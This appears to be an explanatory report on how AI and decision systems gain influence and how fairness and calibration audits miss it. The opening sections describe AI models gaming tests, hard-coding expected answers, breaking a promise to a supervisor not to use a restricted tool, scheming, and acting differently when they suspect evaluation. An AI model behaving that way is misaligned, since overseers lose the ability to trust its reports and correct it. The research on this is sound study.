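Newer models also exploit flaws in how developers score them. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where unintended actions could earn a high score. Every model took such actions at non-negligible rates in most settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. They link the behavior to training reasoning with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward.

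A model can exploit its scoring without representing it, for example by habitually skipping difficult software tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for something closer to a goal. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

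They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards some feature f while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary, defines the measure as follows:

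grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

Documents about a coding style might make a model use that style simply by mentioning it, or by suggesting that users want it too. Using two opposing parties makes these explanations less likely.

The team applied this to intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but then needed it to finish. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they implied that it rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the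 grader more as training went on, while their responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

Good evidence suggests that the method measures what it should. When the team trained models to favor a particular party, the gap on short programming tasks was largest for that party. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which a model relied more on hints about reward and less on direct instructions as capabilities training continued.

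This is evidence that training can produce models that act on a representation of their grader. It is weaker evidence about finished products, because developers add safety training before release. It is not evidence that any model wants influence, because a model might value approval either for its own sake or as a means of avoiding modification or gaining influence later, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish these motives.

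### The behavioral selection model

Redwood Research's *behavioral selection model* is a theory of how such a goal could arise. It holds that patterns of thought and behavior persist to the extent that they cause their own influence in deployment. A pattern's actions lead to reward, reward leads to reinforcement, and reinforcement shapes the behavior of the AI model that the company finally deploys. Patterns that don't lead to their own reinforcement tend to drop out before deployment. *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), also from Redwood Research, restates and extends the theory.

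Redwood distinguishes three kinds of motivation that could do as well as possible under this selection. *Fitness-seekers* want influence through deployment, or something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. *Schemers* want something further along the chain and seek deployment as a means to it. The third kind is a mix of more ordinary motives that together happen to produce the behavior that training favors.

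"Influence through deployment" here means a pattern's effect on the AI's own behavior, not the AI's power in the world. The term has this sense because the theory is about which patterns survive training. Training acts on whatever shapes the AI's outputs, so a pattern that no longer shapes them has no influence in this sense, however widely people use the AI. One could measure this influence by disabling the pattern and recording how much the AI's actions change. The with-and-without comparison for a selection system is similar, but it removes the whole system and measures outcomes for people.

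Influence in either sense can be high while influence in the other is low. Suppose a language model screens applicants for one small shop, and a preference for confident phrasing decides nearly all its choices. The preference has great influence on the model, but the model has almost none on the town's job market. If a thousand employers then adopt the model while an update removes the preference, the model's influence on hiring grows sharply and the preference's influence falls to zero. An AI that wants to be deployed may even be content with a modest role, such as Redwood's example of reviewing code changes alongside other AIs.

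A pattern in a model's selections spreads along with the model when it affects which model people use. For example, managers might adopt a model more widely because its preference for confident phrasing impresses them, which would also spread that preference.

### Fitness-seeking

The best-known fitness-seeker is the reward-seeker, which wants a high reward for the task at hand. Redwood Research argues that nearby goals are about as plausible. For example, an AI might care only about whether its current action is reinforced. When training gives a single reward at the end of a task, as is standard for language models, such an AI behaves exactly like a reward-seeker, so training could produce either. A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the one doing the work in deployment and will give up reward to achieve that. All these goals are simple and apply in every situation. A schemer also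 has to work out that good performance serves some further end, and training may remove this reasoning if it never affects performance.

What Redwood calls an honest test would distinguish an AI that seeks reward from one that seeks influence. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its training process inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker that believed the offer should accept, even if the developers would then never deploy it. An influence-seeker should refuse, because it wants to remain in use. Developers who keep removing the AIs that accept may therefore end up with AIs that hide what they want, which are harder to detect.

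Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into their code. It describes this misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. It also warns that motives may change during deployment. An AI that has only pursued reward may encounter a situation where no reward exists, and one copy that adopts a more ambitious goal could pass it on to others through shared memory. If so, testing an AI's motives before release would not be enough to establish what it will aim at later. The essay calls its analysis speculative, and the case for influence-seekers in particular rests on reasoning about what training might favor, while the experiments on o3 concern the grader's approval.

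### What selection leaves open

Selection explains why some motives would survive training if they arose but, as Redwood acknowledges, not which ones arise. Fitness-seekers, schemers and well-tuned mixtures of motives can all perform about equally well, so the result depends on the other things training favors, such as simplicity. Redwood calls these "implicit priors". It adds that fitness-seekers are far from certain to appear, since some training methods may let well-intentioned models score nearly as high.

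The simulations show how much starting conditions can matter. In Eicher's basic version, the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% when the strength of selection for high scores was varied. In a version with benign, neutral and deceptive clusters of beliefs, raising the deceptive cluster's initial share from 10% to 50% raised the final share of deceptive beliefs from 32% to 55%. The final figures can include beliefs from the neutral cluster that happened to have negative value, so not all of the rise from 10% to 32% is growth of the deceptive cluster. The Q-learner of Krueger and colleagues also failed only from a particular starting point. Neither system resembles a language model, but both are counterexamples to the idea that strong selection makes the starting point irrelevant.

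*demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* proposes that language models come to training already knowing about reward models and typical evaluations, like a volunteer who has read about the experiment beforehand, and that they have no inherent drive toward reward. On this view, a model may be sensitive to a grader without selection having produced a lasting desire for reward, let alone for influence.

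### What motive changes in a diagnosis

Whether a loop exists, and how strong it is, does not depend on motive. If a bank's model takes over more decisions because its past decisions made loan officers trust it, the bank has an influence loop whether the model is a simple formula or a scheming AI. The harm to borrowers it wrongly rejects is the same in both cases. Removing an incentive doesn't necessarily remove the harm, because the behavior may still occur incidentally, as Krueger and colleagues point out. A motive can also exist without a loop. An AI might want wider use and act accordingly, but its efforts have no effect if customers choose between AIs only on price.

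Motive matters more for predicting what happens after someone intervenes. Suppose a screen's reach grows by 5 percentage points a year because managers see its successful hires, and the employer then stops showing them the results. If the growth was a side effect, it stops. If the developer's training rewards wider use, later versions may spread in another way, such as by writing more persuasive summaries of applicants. An AI with wider use as a goal could switch to the summaries without retraining. If growth then continued at 3 points a year, the 2-point drop could understate the effect of the managers' approval, which may have accounted for all 5 points before the summaries replaced part of it. Measuring that effect would require holding the summaries fixed as well.

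A system's motive also affects how far to trust a test of it. A model that represents its grader may behave differently when an auditor is watching, whereas a formula gives the same application the same score either way. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognized a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and answered accordingly, so they changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that any behavioral measure of such a motive depends on changing what the model believes about its oversight, for example by making it believe that nobody is monitoring it. An auditor who wants to know only how much a system changes decisions can leave its beliefs alone, as long as the system behaves the same way during the audit as at other times.

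## What selection-rate and error-rate comparisons show about influence

Most audits of selection systems do not measure how much the system changes decisions. They compare selection rates or error rates across groups. Such a comparison cannot establish whether a system is increasing its own influence, for the following reasons:

1. An impact ratio or an error rate is a calculation on one period's records: who applied, which group they belong to, what the system decided and, for error rates, how each case turned out.
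2. An influence loop is a causal relation between periods. It exists if this year's decisions raise next year's influence.
3. Two systems can have identical records this year even though only one of them has a loop.
4. A calculation gives the same result on identical records, so no value of the metric can tell these two systems apart.

The first premise is uncontroversial. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner likewise describe fairness criteria as constraints on a static objective. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose two employers use the screen from the two-group example, which accepts 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 48 of 100 from group B. One will extend the screen to other jobs if managers like the people it picks. The other has signed a contract that limits the screen to support jobs. Their first-year records can be identical, because the employers differ only in how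 they would respond to the hires, and the year's applications contain no information about that.

Suppose the first employer decides on 2,000 applications a round, half from each group, and the screen spreads as in the earlier model of growing reach.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (%) | 10 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 28.9 | 39.2 |
| Applicants screened | 200 | 290 | 414 | 578 | 784 |
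| Accepted from group A | 60 | 87 | 124 | 173 | 235 |
| Accepted from group B | 48 | 70 | 99 | 139 | 188 |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The screen's reach almost quadruples, but its impact ratio, error rates and calibration stay the same because the later applicants resemble the earlier ones. Now suppose a third employer's screen accepts 60 of 100 applicants from A and 30 of 100 from B, and handles 200 applications every round. Its impact ratio is 0.50, far below the four-fifths benchmark, but its reach does not grow. An auditor who took a low ratio as a warning of growing influence would flag this screen instead of the one whose reach is growing.

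The argument concerns what a metric can establish by itself, and a metric may still be evidence about influence when combined with other knowledge. If regulators blocked every screen with a selection-rate ratio below 0.80, most of the screens that spread would have higher ratios, and a low ratio would predict slow growth. But that prediction depends on knowing that regulators enforce the rule, and it would fail if they stopped.

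### Tracking the metrics over time

Auditors can learn more by repeating the calculation every year. If a ratio was steady for five years and began to fall the year after an employer introduced a screen, the screen is a plausible cause. A ratio that stays at 0.80 for ten years is some evidence against a strong disparity loop, unless something else offset the loop's effect.

An outside change can produce the same trend as a loop. Suppose two employers' screens both accept 60% of group A every year, while the acceptance rate for group B falls from 48% to 42% to 36%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's falls from 0.80 to 0.70 to 0.60. At the first employer, good applicants whom the screen rejected told their friends not to apply. At the second, a rival company opened across town and hired the strongest candidates from group B. The yearly figures are identical, but only the first employer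 has a disparity loop. Neither trend shows that the screen's influence grew, since each screen still handles the same jobs.

*FairSense* (2025) describes a similar problem in lending. A system that initially approves both groups at equal rates can become unfair because people it rejects apply elsewhere, and each credit inquiry lowers their score. The outcome depends both on things the bank controls, such as the approval threshold, and on things it doesn't, such as how credit scores respond to inquiries. Waiting for a clearer trend may not help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) warn in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that background economic conditions may outweigh the effect of the bank's decisions over longer periods.

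A loop that affects both groups equally leaves no trend in the ratio, as the table above illustrates. Managers' growing deference to a screen also leaves no trend if the auditor calculates the ratio from the screen's recommendations. The ratio will be the same in the first and fourth years even if managers follow 20% of the recommendations in the first and 90% in the fourth. A ratio calculated from all of the employer's decisions would be more likely to change, and a later section considers what that change would mean.

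### Outcomes of rejected applicants

Error rates are also uncertain because the employer does not know how rejected applicants would have done, a problem known as selective labels. In the two-group example, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates among qualified applicants could therefore be anything from 59 percentage points in A's favor to 47 points in B's. A yearly series of such estimates could rise or fall only because the auditor changed an assumption about the missing outcomes.

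Growing reach can make this worse. While recruiters still handle some applications, they hire a few people whom the screen would have rejected, and the employer learns how those people perform. In the example, 920 of the 2,000 applicants would score 0.25. Suppose recruiters hire 30% of the low scorers they handle. When the screen's reach is 10%, the employer can observe the performance of about 248 low scorers. This falls to 168 at 39% reach and 14 at 95%. An employer that waits until the screen handles nearly all applications will therefore have almost nobody to compare with the screen's picks. Even the 248 may be unrepresentative, since recruiters presumably chose them for a reason.

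Some online platforms recommend people to connect with. A platform that shows members of one group less often also records fewer successful connections for that group, which can lead it to show them less in future. To address this, *COPF* (Li and Zou, 2026) proposes that the platform choose some recommendations at random and record each candidate's probability of appearing. If it chooses at random one time in ten and shows 10 of 100 candidates, everyone has at least a 1% chance of appearing. The platform can then estimate how much being shown helps members of each group and reduce differences between groups. It also sets a minimum benefit, because it could otherwise make the groups equal by showing nobody anything useful.

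In their experiments on two real streams of connections and one synthetic stream, this reduced the worst spikes in disparity but modestly lowered the quality of the rankings. An employer could do something similar by hiring a few low-scoring applicants at random, though this would be more expensive. Knowing these outcomes would improve the error-rate estimates but would not reveal an influence loop, because the original two-group table already included every outcome and was still compatible with both growth and no growth.

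### Fairness constraints and their delayed effects

Even a perfectly measured disparity may be a poor guide to what happens next. Liu and colleagues model a bank that lends to two groups with different distributions of credit scores. The bank sets a threshold for each group to maximize its profit, either freely or subject to a constraint that it must lend to both groups at equal rates or meet equal opportunity. Borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose them:

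average change in a group's score = Σ over scores x of (share of the group with score x) × (share of them who get a loan) × (c₊·ρ(x) + c₋·(1 − ρ(x)))

Here ρ(x) is the probability that someone with score x repays, c₊ is the gain in score after repayment, and c₋ is the change after default, which is negative. In this model, people who don't get a loan keep their current score.

Liu and colleagues assume that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment (c₊ = 75) and falls by 150 after default (c₋ = −150). A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score if they have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, lending is profitable only above an 80% chance. A loan to someone with a 70% chance would lose the bank money on average but raise the borrower's score by an expected 7.5 points. At 60%, the borrower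 would lose an expected 15 points. Relaxing the threshold for the disadvantaged group thus raises its average score at first, but each loan to someone below two-thirds lowers that average, and enough of these loans leave the group worse off than if it had received no loans.

In simulations based on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, requiring equal lending rates lowered black borrowers' average score, but requiring equal opportunity did not. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a repaid loan, none of the policies lowered black borrowers' average score, presumably because the bank was then more cautious with everyone.

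In general, either constraint can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Equal lending rates are most likely to cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less profit by lending more to that group than by lending less to the majority. Equal opportunity can instead reduce lending to the disadvantaged group's good borrowers, if an unconstrained bank would already accept a larger share of them than of the majority's. Maximizing profit never lowers a group's average score as long as the bank's lending standard is stricter than borrowers' interests require. Both constraints become more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores.

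So knowing that a lender satisfies a fairness criterion today is not enough to predict even whether the group's position will improve or decline. Liu and colleagues also compare each policy with the profit-maximizing one, which measures the policy's influence relative to that baseline. But in their model the bank makes every lending decision and there is only one round, so the model cannot show influence growing.

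Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, extend the model by having the same applicants return with their new scores. They ask when a lender would have done at least as well, on both its own losses and fairness, by giving fairness more weight from the start. Suppose fairness means reducing the worse-off group's rejection rate. Accepting applicants just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing, and those who repay return as better customers. If accepting such applicants leaves them cheaper to serve on average than rejecting them does, giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice.

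The weight on fairness runs from 0, for a lender that considers only its losses, to 1, for one that considers only fairness. In simulations on US credit data, with a loss of 150 points for a default and 50 for a rejection, every weight below about 0.19 was worse than some higher weight when repayment earned 75 points. When repayment earned 150 points, that threshold was 0.27. The result is less favorable if fairness means closing the gap between the groups, because the lender can do that by rejecting more white applicants, who made up 88% of the population. Under that definition, the lender's later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness.

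Valdrighi and colleagues also give a reason to distrust a trend that looks good. In one simulation, scores could only fall, and only after a default. Accepting somewhat more black applicants improved the lender's accuracy in the next round, because it could then correctly reject those who had defaulted. Rejection can have a similar effect if it makes people less qualified. In the two-group example, the screen accepts 36 of 49 qualified applicants from group B, or 73%, compared with 82% in group A. Suppose that 5 of the 13 it wrongly rejected spend the next year out of work and lose the skills the job requires. If everyone reapplies and the screen makes the same decisions, it will accept 36 of 44 qualified applicants from group B, which is also 82%. The screen will then satisfy equal opportunity, but only because five people lost their skills.

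*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) followed a simulated lender for much longer and let its decisions affect who applied. The population had 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men started out wealthier. People applied more often if their group was wealthier or had received more approvals. A lender trained to satisfy equal opportunity soon reduced the difference in approval rates to 0.01. After that, the constraint no longer affected its choices, and it behaved much like a lender trained only for profit. Men eventually applied about four times as often as women. The share of women who received a loan in each episode peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the men's share kept rising. The final wealth gap was 1,087, compared with 1,181 for the lender trained only for profit. A lender trained to close the wealth gap itself reduced it to 47 and kept about two thirds of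 the profit.

The exact figures matter little, since they varied considerably across ten runs and the researchers assumed that approvals encourage applications. But an auditor who tracked approval rates would have seen nearly equal rates for men and women even as the lender's dealings with the two groups diverged. Unlike an audit of approval rates, the simulator can hold application rates fixed, which would stop past approvals from affecting later applications.

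Palit and colleagues extend the argument about identical records to any number of periods. If a lender keeps rejecting a group until its members stop applying, the lender gets no new data about them. Two lending policies that would treat those people differently can then produce the same records but lead to different futures.

### Error rates that shift after deployment

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, studied what happens to fairness measures when people begin to act on a prediction. They assumed that the population stays the same and only the decisions change. Under that assumption, the share of each group that gets a positive prediction stays the same, so if those shares were equal before, they remain equal. Error rates generally change, because the decisions affect the outcomes.

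In their example, a lender wants to know which loan applicants will become homeowners. Without a loan, low-income applicants have a 30% chance and high-income applicants an 80% chance, and a loan multiplies the odds by ten. A predictor based on income predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners. At first, 30% of them get loans, and the prediction is correct for 55% of them, men and women alike. The lender responds by approving 90% of low-income women. Far more of these women then buy homes, so the prediction is correct for only 24% of them. By this measure, the predictor has become unfair to women because the loans helped more of them buy homes.

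This is the closest that error-rate measures come to detecting influence. Mishler and Dalmasso note that the more a predictor affects decisions, the further its fairness and accuracy can move from what they were in training. But the gap between groups doesn't reliably reveal this influence. If the lender approved 90% of low-income applicants of both sexes, 24% of negative predictions would be correct for each sex, and the gap would remain zero even though the predictor had changed 1.5 times as many decisions. An auditor would have to track the share of negative predictions that were correct, which fell from 55% to 24%, and then rule out other explanations, such as cheaper mortgages.

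Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measuring fairness against counterfactual outcomes instead, such as whether each applicant would have bought a home without a loan. If the population stays the same, changes in the lender's decisions don't affect these measures. This makes them better suited to judging whether a predictor is fair, but it also means they cannot show that its influence on decisions has grown. They also require estimating what would have happened to people who got loans if they had not received them.

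*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that the basic framework for studying performativity has no memory. The population responds to each deployed model as if it were the first. A model that is never retrained therefore has the same effect in every round, so the framework cannot represent managers coming to trust it more over time. Representing that kind of influence loop requires the extended framework, in which the population's response also depends on its previous state.

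### What the law asks for

The best-established legal tests, such as the four-fifths rule, use data from a single period. The federal guidelines that contain this rule allow evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable, but the purpose is to enlarge the sample, and the guidelines don't require a check for trends. A smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if the employer's actions disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. The guidelines therefore take account of an employer's effect on its own applicant pool, but only where that effect differs by group. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but it did not amend Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, under which workers can still bring such claims themselves.

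New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that produces scores, these ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require the auditor to calculate error rates.

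Employers must publish a summary that includes the number of applicants, so comparing several years' summaries may show that a tool is handling more people. To calculate the tool's reach, a reader would also need to know how many applicants it did not handle, and some audits pool data from several employers. Influence does help determine which tools the law covers. For example, a tool is covered if its output counts for more than any other criterion or overrules a person's conclusion. A tool could therefore become subject to the audit because managers had begun to defer to it, but the audit would not measure how much they deferred.

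Of these laws, only the EU AI Act mentions feedback loops, in Article 15. The clause applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any such loops. An impact ratio could not demonstrate compliance, because the clause concerns how outputs in one period affect inputs in a later one. But the clause covers only part of what this report calls an influence loop. It excludes a hiring screen that never learns from new data and spreads because managers like its picks. Arguably, it also excludes a screen that keeps learning and gains influence without producing biased outputs.

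Developers were due to comply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed this shortly before the deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools and credit scores, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

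## What calibration shows about influence

A calibration check compares predictions with later outcomes, so it may detect a system's influence where a comparison between groups does not. If scores were accurate before anyone acted on them but inaccurate afterwards, those actions may have changed the outcomes. But the check can miss influence when a prediction helps make itself true, or when predictions become accurate again because the operator retrained the model on outcomes it helped produce.

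### Harmful predictions that still rank patients well

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) takes as its main example a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Its researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the model gives them lower scores and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited from it.

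Suppose that there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy has no effect on survival with a slow-growing tumor.

| | Slow-growing tumor | Fast-growing tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Survival predicted by the model | 80% | 50% |
| Survivors if the hospital treats everyone | 80 | 50 |
| Survivors if it follows the model | 80 | 30 |

Following the model instead of treating everyone reduces the number of survivors from 130 of 200 patients to 110. The model's influence is this drop of 10 percentage points in survival.

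A common measure of accuracy, the *AUC* (area under the curve), would still improve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When a model gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of deaths that had the lower one. If the hospital treats everyone, these shares are 80 of 130 (62%) and 50 of 70 (71%), for an AUC of 0.66. If it follows the model, they are 80 of 110 (73%) and 70 of 90 (78%), for an AUC of 0.75. The model ranks patients better because following it causes 20 more low-scoring patients to die.

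Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result in a simple setting. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome exceeds a threshold set between the two groups' predictions. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never makes the outcome less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall. Treating only the higher-scoring group either raises that group's outcome rate or lowers the other's, depending on what doctors did before, and either change widens the gap. The result holds regardless of the model's initial accuracy.

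A falling AUC can be good news. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks, and doctors who previously treated no one start giving a drug to the high-risk half of 200 patients. The rate in that half falls from 40% to 25%, while the low-risk half stays at 20%. There are 15 fewer heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.54, and a hospital that looked only at the AUC might withdraw the model. In the simple setting, anyone who knows the earlier policy and whether the predicted outcome is desirable can work out what a change in AUC means:

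| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | If AUC rises, the model did | If AUC falls, the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harm | Good |
| Desirable | Treat no one | Good | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Good | Harm |
| Undesirable | Treat no one | Harm | Good |

Harmful cases can occur with ordinary treatments. In simulations where the treatment was beneficial on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues still found harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1.

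With more than two groups, the AUC may not change at all. Suppose that a hospital treats three groups of 100 patients, with survival rates of 80%, 60% and 20%, and then stops treating the lower two. If the treatment had helped only the middle group, that group's survival rate falls to 40% and 20 more patients die. The AUC is 0.77 both before and after.

### Calibration of a model that stays the same

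Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy case. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, but only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if each group's treatment stays the same or changes in a way that does not affect the predicted outcome. This is because each score belongs to only one group, so if a score is right both before and after deployment, that group's outcome rate has not changed.

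They conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. This is too strong if the treatment has other effects that matter. Suppose the hospital had instead used the predictions to stop treating patients with slow-growing tumors. Survival would have stayed at 80% and 50%, as predicted, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects, which was the hospital's aim. A calibration check can detect influence only on the outcome the model predicts.

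The theorem also concerns averages. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 50%, and withdrawing a treatment lowers survival by 10 percentage points among half of them and raises it by the same amount among the other half. Fifty patients still survive, so the score is still calibrated, although the decision changed who was likely to live.

Conversely, a model can lose calibration without having influenced anything. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) shows that the effect of a change in case-mix, the composition of a group of patients, depends on what the model predicts. A prognosis model predicts effects from causes, such as survival from tumor growth, so a change in case-mix affects its AUC but not its calibration. If the hospital still treated everyone but had 190 patients with slow-growing tumors and 10 with fast-growing ones, the AUC would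 be 0.54 instead of 0.66, but both scores would still be right.

A diagnosis model predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. For such a model, a change in case-mix changes calibration but not the AUC. Suppose a test detects 80% of flu cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of people without flu. If half the patients have flu, a positive result means an 89% chance of flu. If only a tenth have it, the same result means a 47% chance, even though nobody has acted on the test.

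Lost calibration is better evidence of influence when an algorithm makes a forecast, such as a survival estimate or a hiring score, than when it makes a diagnosis. Even for a forecast, something else could have changed the outcomes, such as a new drug or a recession.

A single failed check also doesn't show that influence is growing. Suppose doctors follow the radiotherapy model for a quarter of patients with fast-growing tumors in the first year and for all of them by the fourth. Survival in this group falls from 45% to 30% over that time, so the model's error grows from 5 points to 20. If nothing else changed, the error would grow with the model's influence. That still would not establish an influence loop, since the hospital's managers may have ordered the doctors to follow the model.

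### Retraining on the changed outcomes

Many operators retrain their models regularly, which removes the evidence. A new model fitted to the hospital's latest records would predict survival of 80% and 30%. These scores are calibrated, and the AUC is 0.75, higher than when the hospital first tested the model. Patients with fast-growing tumors still score below the threshold, so the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy from them, and next year's records match the new scores. The treatment policy still causes 20 extra deaths among every 200 patients, but only the records from before deployment could reveal this.

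*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a case where the old records would not be enough either. Venovenous ECMO is a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a hospital stops offering it to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and this excludes people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to help them, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on them.

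Anyone who uses a calibrated score needs to know which treatment the past patients received. The 30% survival rate in the retrained model describes patients who received no radiotherapy. A doctor who assumes that they did receive it may conclude that treatment cannot help these patients. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a mathematical example of such a mistake. A patient's condition alone would lead to an outcome of 1, where higher is better, and a perfectly calibrated model predicts 2. A doctor who knows that past patients usually received one unit more than a reference dose infers that each unit adds 1, and gives the treatment. A doctor who wrongly believes that they received one unit less infers that each unit subtracts 1, and withholds it, which lowers the patient's expected outcome by 1 even though the prediction was correct.

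*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome. Suppose doctors predict that two patients will die and therefore withdraw treatment from both. One would have lived with treatment. The other would have died anyway, so the prediction changed only how that patient died. The hospital's records are identical for both patients, so it cannot learn from them how often its predictions cause deaths that treatment would have prevented.

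A partial remedy is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. It also proposes comparing these outcomes with cases where doctors had no prediction or treated a patient despite a prediction of a poor outcome. Like low-scoring job applicants whom recruiters hire anyway, such cases become rarer as the model is used more widely, and they may not be typical.

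### Performative stability

The retrained radiotherapy model is *performatively stable*, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded this area of research. A model is performatively stable if no other model of the same type would fit the data that it produces any better. Retraining therefore returns the same model. The process that leads there is *repeated risk minimization*:

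θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θ(t))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the loss penalizes inaccurate predictions, and D(θ(t)) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model from round t.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate stability with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic can describe a bank. Suppose 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would repay if predictions had no effect. Borrowers who are predicted to be more likely to repay get better terms, which make repayment easier. Each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the repayment rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2. The table shows the first group, with influence measured relative to its 70% baseline.

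| Model | Predicted repayment (%) | Actual repayment (%) | Calibration error (points) | Influence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 74 | 4 | 4 |
| Retrained once | 74 | 74.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Retrained twice | 74.8 | 74.96 | 0.16 | 4.96 |
| Stable | 75 | 75 | 0 | 5 |

Calibration improves as influence grows and is perfect at maximum influence. Repayment rises from 70% to 75% in one group and falls from 30% to 25% in the other, so the gap widens from 40 points to 50. An auditor who checked only the final model would find accurate predictions for both groups.

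The error in each row equals the growth in influence since the previous model, because each model predicts the outcome rate that the previous one produced. The error measures this growth only if nothing else affects repayment, and it becomes too small to detect after a few rounds.

Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities:

* ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
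* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
* γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. More curvature keeps the best-fitting model from moving far when the data shift.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, the models converge to a single stable one. In the bank example, β and γ cancel out and ε is 0.2, so the error shrinks to a fifth each round. If each point of prediction moved repayment by a full point, retraining would drive the predictions to 100% for one group and 0% for the other.

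The proof requires a smooth loss with positive curvature, and retraining can fail to converge if any condition does not hold. For neural networks, the loss usually lacks the required curvature in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) does not require this curvature, but it assumes a stronger limit on how the data respond to the model.

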